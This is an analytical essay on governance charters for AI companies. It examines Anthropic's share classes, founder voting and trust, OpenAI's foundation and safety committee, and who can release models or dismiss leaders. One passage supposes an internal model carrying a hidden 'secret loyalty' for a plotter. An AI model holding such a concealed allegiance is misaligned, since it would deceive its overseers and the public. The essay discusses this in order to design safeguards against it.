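Deaths and departures can concentrate power without anyone intending it. Suppose seven founders jointly control most of a company's votes and decide by majority how to use them. At first, four have to agree. After four have died or left, two are enough, and eventually the last founder decides alone. Anthropic's founders hold a special share jointly, so the terms on which it expires matter a great deal. It would be safer for a seventh of the group's original votes to lapse each time a founder died or left.

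Split keys raise a similar problem. If unlocking the weights takes six of nine key parts, losing four would make the weights permanently unreadable. Someone who leaves could also keep a copy of their part. The project should therefore re-encrypt the weights with a new key, issue new parts and destroy every copy of the weights that the old key can unlock.

In a merger, the buyer may promise to respect the mission and then reorganise the business, as Ben & Jerry's directors found. A board should treat the sale of a model as a release of its weights and require the same number of votes for both. A rival can also hire the staff without buying the company, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. The charter can't prevent that, but it can keep the new employer from getting the weights and the computing power.

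A charter offers less protection against nationalisation, because a government can change the law that gives the charter its force. Legislators may also take too long to decide who should control a nationalised project. Congress argued over who should control the Manhattan Project's work, so the US Army did not hand it to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission until 1 January 1947, sixteen months after Japan surrendered. A government that took over an AI project might develop several generations of models in that time. Legislators and the project could draft a statute in advance that kept the auditors, the logs and the division of decisions, though the government could ignore it.

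A company that has promised to spend far more than it has could realistically go bankrupt and be dissolved. Its model weights are valuable property and could be sold to the highest bidder to repay creditors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its administrators sold its Anthropic shares to help repay customers, and the largest buyer was a fund owned by Abu Dhabi. To avoid a similar sale of its weights, a project could place them with a separate custodian from the start and never use them as collateral for a loan. A bankruptcy court might still challenge this arrangement.

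Intelsat closed its original operation in a more orderly way in 2001, when its members transferred the satellites to a private company but kept a small treaty organisation to make sure the company kept serving countries that depended on it. MacAskill's draft makes the project the owner of its models but has no clause on who gets them if the project ends. Giving every member a copy would be the simplest way to divide them, but it would put extremely dangerous technology in many hands at once. Destroying the models would be safer in that respect, but it could cut off hospitals or power companies that relied on them, so a custodian might need to run the existing models for a year or two.

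A leader could also escape the charter by closing the project and buying its models for a new company that he controls. Closing the project should require at least as many votes as changing the charter's most protected clause, and the people who vote to close it should not be allowed to buy its assets.

### Test questions for a charter

A reviewer can check for most of these weaknesses with a few questions.

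| Question | Case that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| Can the person who declares an emergency also receive its powers? | A Roman consul could not name himself dictator |
| Do the powers end if nobody votes? | The decree of February 1933 lasted until 1945 |
| Can the leader dismiss the people who could end the emergency? | Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag in 1930 |
| Does renewal get harder each time? | Israel's parliament could renew its emergency indefinitely by simple majority |
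| Can anyone change the charter during an emergency? | Hitler's cabinet gained the power to make laws in March 1933 |
| What happens if the members miss a deadline for new terms? | Intelsat's interim agreement continued for three years after its target date |
| Do a leader's promises bind his successors? | Congress ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946 |
| Who gets the weights if the project runs out of money? | FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares |

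## Checking a charter: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. To sell them, Anthropic had to publish a long account of who controls it, so outsiders can now check its charter much more closely than before. Part of OpenAI's charter is also public, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to it in 2025.

A reviewer can check any project's charter in five steps:

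1. List the decisions that one person could misuse, such as releasing a model, changing the model specification, dismissing the chief executive and amending the charter.
2. For each decision, count the fewest people who can make it. Someone who sits on two bodies counts once. Read the rules on ties, empty seats and quorums as well. Under Delaware's default rules, four directors out of seven can hold a meeting, and three of those four can then decide for the whole board.
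3. Follow the appointment chain from each of those people until it leaves the project or comes back to a name already on the list.
4. Look for overrides. Find out who can reverse the decision, replace the people who made it or change the rule, and how many of them have to agree.
5. Ask what the overseers can see, and what would happen if the leader ignored them.

If the project had published all its documents, a lawyer could do the first four steps from them alone. The fifth step requires interviews and some guesswork.

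### Five classes of share

In a simple company, each share carries one vote and an equal part of the profits. Anthropic separates votes from profits, and its registration statement of 26 October describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Part of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
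| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC, which has one share | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of all votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |

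Class A shares give buyers an ordinary financial stake but almost no power. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that, according to the filing, these shareholders generally cannot change the result of any vote. Class N shares have no votes, but they usually turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic has put about 5 per cent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares, so its managers can't use the fund's holding to vote for themselves.

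### What four founders can decide

Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share. As the news site Protos points out, any four of them can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. In these votes, shareholders fill the three board seats that the trust does not control.

The founders' voting power is far greater than their financial stake. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares on 30 September, according to figures in Financial Express. The fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic, and any four of them own about 6 per cent.

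Selling more shares will not weaken them. If the Class A shares carry A votes in total, the Class F share carries

(50.1 ÷ 49.9) × A ≈ 1.004A.

Each billion new Class A shares therefore adds slightly more than a billion votes to the founders' single share.

Requiring four people is an improvement on requiring one only if the four decide independently. Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister. All seven founders came from OpenAI, and The Straits Times describes them as a close-knit group that has stayed united since. They might well vote together even when they should disagree.

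If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70 per cent of the Class A votes support a resolution, so do 70 per cent of the Class F votes. Public shareholders can therefore decide a question only when the founders are divided. With seven members, a yes-or-no vote can deadlock only if someone abstains.

The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. When only three are left, two people could control most of the votes in a company worth over a trillion dollars. If the others left suddenly, a single founder might hold the share alone for up to 90 days. If a seventh of the share's votes had lapsed with each departure, the last three founders would together have about 21 per cent of the company's votes.

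The share has no fixed end date. thezvi expects it to last well beyond the point when Anthropic thinks AI progress will become too fast for people to follow, so the founders would be in control during the period that matters most.

Under Delaware law, a merger or an amendment to the company's certificate of incorporation normally requires the approval of both the directors and the shareholders. If the whole board attends, that means at least four directors and four founders. The two Amodeis belong to both groups, so six people could be enough, or five if the founders gave the third seat they control to another founder. At least one of those people would have to be a director elected by the trust. Clauses that protect the trust are harder to change, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that altering the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

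### The trust and its four seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust guards Anthropic's mission. It can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and its Class T share has no expiry date. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to elect directors willing to do so.

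If the trustees decide by majority, three of them could elect four directors, who could then dismiss Dario Amodei. No smaller group could start that process, and none of the three would work for Anthropic. This is a strong formal power, so the choice of trustees is very important.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to a company statement quoted by loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The company's executives picked the first trustees, so the chain of appointments traces back to them. A one-year term is also short for an overseer, because a trustee who often disagrees with the others needs their votes again within months. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

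The trust had four trustees for its five seats when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke are members, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. A majority is still three, so it takes two dissenters to block the others.

The trust has been slow to use its main power. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. In May one of those appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to loops.

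That left three directors elected by the trust, the two Amodeis, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by preferred shareholders. The certificate in force at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so his side would have won a three-to-three split with the trust's directors. A motion to dismiss him would have failed on the same split even if his conflict of interest had kept him from breaking the tie, because three votes out of six are not a majority. The trust had its majority for a few weeks, then went without it for more than four months. A reviewer of the listed company should check whether the tie-break survived and whether the trust has filled the vacant seat.

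One of the four seats also seems to have special terms, since thezvi calls it "trickier" than the others. If the trust cannot freely fill or empty that seat, it fully controls only three of the seven seats.

Nasdaq's rules create another weakness. They normally require independent directors to select or recommend board candidates, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that Anthropic counts as controlled because the trust elects a majority of its board. The trust's power therefore exempts the company from a rule that would keep executives out of nominations. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. The trustees can ignore any names she suggests for their four seats, but it is worth asking whether they ever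 have.

### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). The company's certificate did not grant this power, so loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. In the listed company, according to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This could give a few early employees most of the influence. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 early employees have each pledged shares worth $500 million, and 5,000 others have each pledged $5 million. The first group would account for $50 billion of the $75 billion total, and any 76 of its members would have a majority of the Class E votes. If a simple majority of each group were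 enough, four founders and 76 employees could overrule the trust, and all 80 would work for the company it is supposed to oversee. A higher threshold would make an override harder.

The weakest point in Anthropic's charter is that if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could ask the staff to help them reverse the decision. The staff might only have to vote, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave in 2023. Employees also depend on managers for their jobs and unvested shares, so they are not independent of the founders.

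Self-selecting trustees need some check. A safer override might let the founders and employees suspend one of the trust's decisions for 30 days and send it to an outside panel. The panel would hear both sides before anyone reversed the decision.

Class E and Class F expire together. Once too few founders remain, public shareholders will elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. KSL reports that the board will then become staggered, with only some directors up for election each year. The trust will keep its majority, and nobody will be able to overrule it unless another override replaces the present one. Anthropic's trustees may therefore go from having too little power to having too little supervision once the founders leave.

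### What Anthropic and its critics say

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders' votes make it harder for an outside company to buy Anthropic against its wishes, or for impatient investors to remove directors who delay a profitable model. This argument is reasonable for anyone who fears investors more than founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special share, rather than simply imposing it.

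Investors may also have done fairly well under similar arrangements. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Successful founders may find it easier to demand extra votes, which would explain some of the gap. Share prices also don't measure whether founders with extra votes take greater risks with other people's safety.

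The company has also claimed that its design avoids what happened at OpenAI. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled assuring worried investors and customers in 2023 that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to the company while it designed the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The founders' new share makes Israel's assurance more plausible, mainly because a board that turned against them would now find it harder to win. That will reassure investors, but it should worry anyone who wants the board to be able to remove a dangerous leader.

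Critics also object to secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque, and loops urged Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint. This is a fair criticism of a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity. If the voting agreement required the trustees to choose directors from a list, for example, their majority would give them much less control.

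Bilanz also writes that the trust can stop company decisions, but under the filing it would have to do this through its directors. The trustees get advance notice of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, so they could ask the directors to intervene. The notices that loops describes would help against a sale of the model weights, but the trustees would not learn from them that an executive was misusing a model inside the company.

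It is also unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Popular AI concludes that executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy Claude, while the board supervises them. The charter specifies in detail who elects the directors but leaves the decisions that could do the most harm largely to management.

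### OpenAI after October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint and remove every director of the company, although its 26 per cent stake would not normally be enough to choose a board. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general preserves that right. The right does not depend on the size of the stake, so selling new shares would not by itself weaken it.

The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and many of them also sit on the company's board, so they might have to dismiss themselves in order to dismiss the company's directors. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the agreement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out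 grants.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to the company's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, serves on the foundation's board but not the company's, so he does not have to overrule decisions he helped make as a company director. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's trustees in 2023, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He can observe the company's board but has no vote.

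Unless the committee intervenes, one person can release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee has to notice a problem and act before the release, so it needs the test results early. Its power to halt releases may also not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, where a secret loyalty would be most useful to a plotter. OpenAI announced its pauses in 2026 as its own decisions, so they don't show whether the committee would overrule Altman.

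The attorneys general are the clearest link between OpenAI's charter and people outside the company. Voters elect both of them, and OpenAI cannot drop its undertakings without their agreement. This is a good example of Davidson and colleagues' argument that a safeguard binding two parties is harder to remove. However, an attorney general can agree to weaken the conditions, and a successor may care less about enforcing them.

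A stock market listing could test this. When Anthropic filed its first confidential papers in June 2026, OpenAI was preparing to do the same and hoped to list that autumn at a value of up to $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. A critic interviewed by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure put off investors, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general had already let OpenAI drop the cap on profits after an investor objected. One clear benefit of a listing is that OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's, so outsiders could check the parts of OpenAI's charter that are still private.

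### The two charters side by side

The table assumes that everyone entitled to vote takes part, that no seats are empty and that boards and trustees decide by majority.

| Decision | Smallest deciding group | Possible override |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** release a model | Probably the chief executive | Four of seven directors |
| **Anthropic:** dismiss the chief executive | Four of seven directors | Three of five trustees, by replacing directors; possibly founders and employees together |
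| **Anthropic:** elect four directors | Three of five trustees | Founders and employees together |
| **Anthropic:** elect the other three directors | Four of seven founders | None among shareholders while Class F lasts |
| **Anthropic:** amend an ordinary clause of the certificate | Five or six people who include four directors and four founders | The trust, by replacing directors before the vote |
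| **OpenAI:** release a model | The chief executive or someone he designates | A majority of the safety committee |
| **OpenAI:** dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the company's directors | A majority of the foundation's directors, by replacing the company's |
| **OpenAI:** appoint the company's directors | A majority of the foundation's directors | The attorneys general, if the company breaks their conditions |
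| **OpenAI:** weaken the conditions of 2025 | OpenAI and the attorney general who set the condition | None inside the company |

OpenAI has the better rule for releases, because people outside management have an explicit right to stop one. It also needs a public official's consent to weaken its main safeguards, while Anthropic can change its charter without government consent. Anthropic better separates its trustees from its board, since the trustees choose the people who run the company but don't run it themselves. It would lose much of that advantage if the founders could easily win an override vote.

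Neither company reliably requires several people to agree before someone changes whom its AI obeys. Anthropic's executives control Claude's training, and OpenAI's committee can order changes to safety procedures, but only after it learns of a problem. Both companies could improve on this with little effort by requiring, say, five of seven directors to approve any change to the model specification, including the versions used only by staff.

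### One founder at SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, shows how much it matters whether one founder or a group holds power. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's recent listing, which concentrated power in Elon Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people. If Musk's shares give him a majority of the votes, he can decide an ordinary shareholder vote alone, and the directors who are supposed to supervise him keep their seats only as long as he wants them to.

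Dario Amodei would have to persuade three other founders to win the same vote, and even then he could not choose most of the board. Musk's arrangement avoids deadlock and makes it obvious whom to blame, but no other shareholder can correct him. The arrangement is close to what Sutskever and Brockman rejected at OpenAI in 2017.

### What the documents cannot show

A reviewer who read OpenAI's charter in October 2023 would have correctly concluded that four directors could dismiss Altman, but could not have predicted from it that he would return within five days of his dismissal.

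Anthropic's prospectus has the same limits. It lists the trustees, but it can't show who first suggested Bernanke and Stubbs, or whether the trustees would defy founders they like and admire. It also can't show whether the engineers who control access to the weights would obey a new chief executive if Amodei told them not to.

A rehearsal would answer some of these questions. The trustees and directors could spend a day working through an imaginary dismissal with the staff who would have to carry it out. They could also ask Amazon and Google whose instructions each company would follow if two people claimed to run Anthropic. OpenAI's foundation could rehearse halting a release. If nobody could explain how to stop a model that had already reached customers, the committee's power would be much weaker than it appears in the memorandum.
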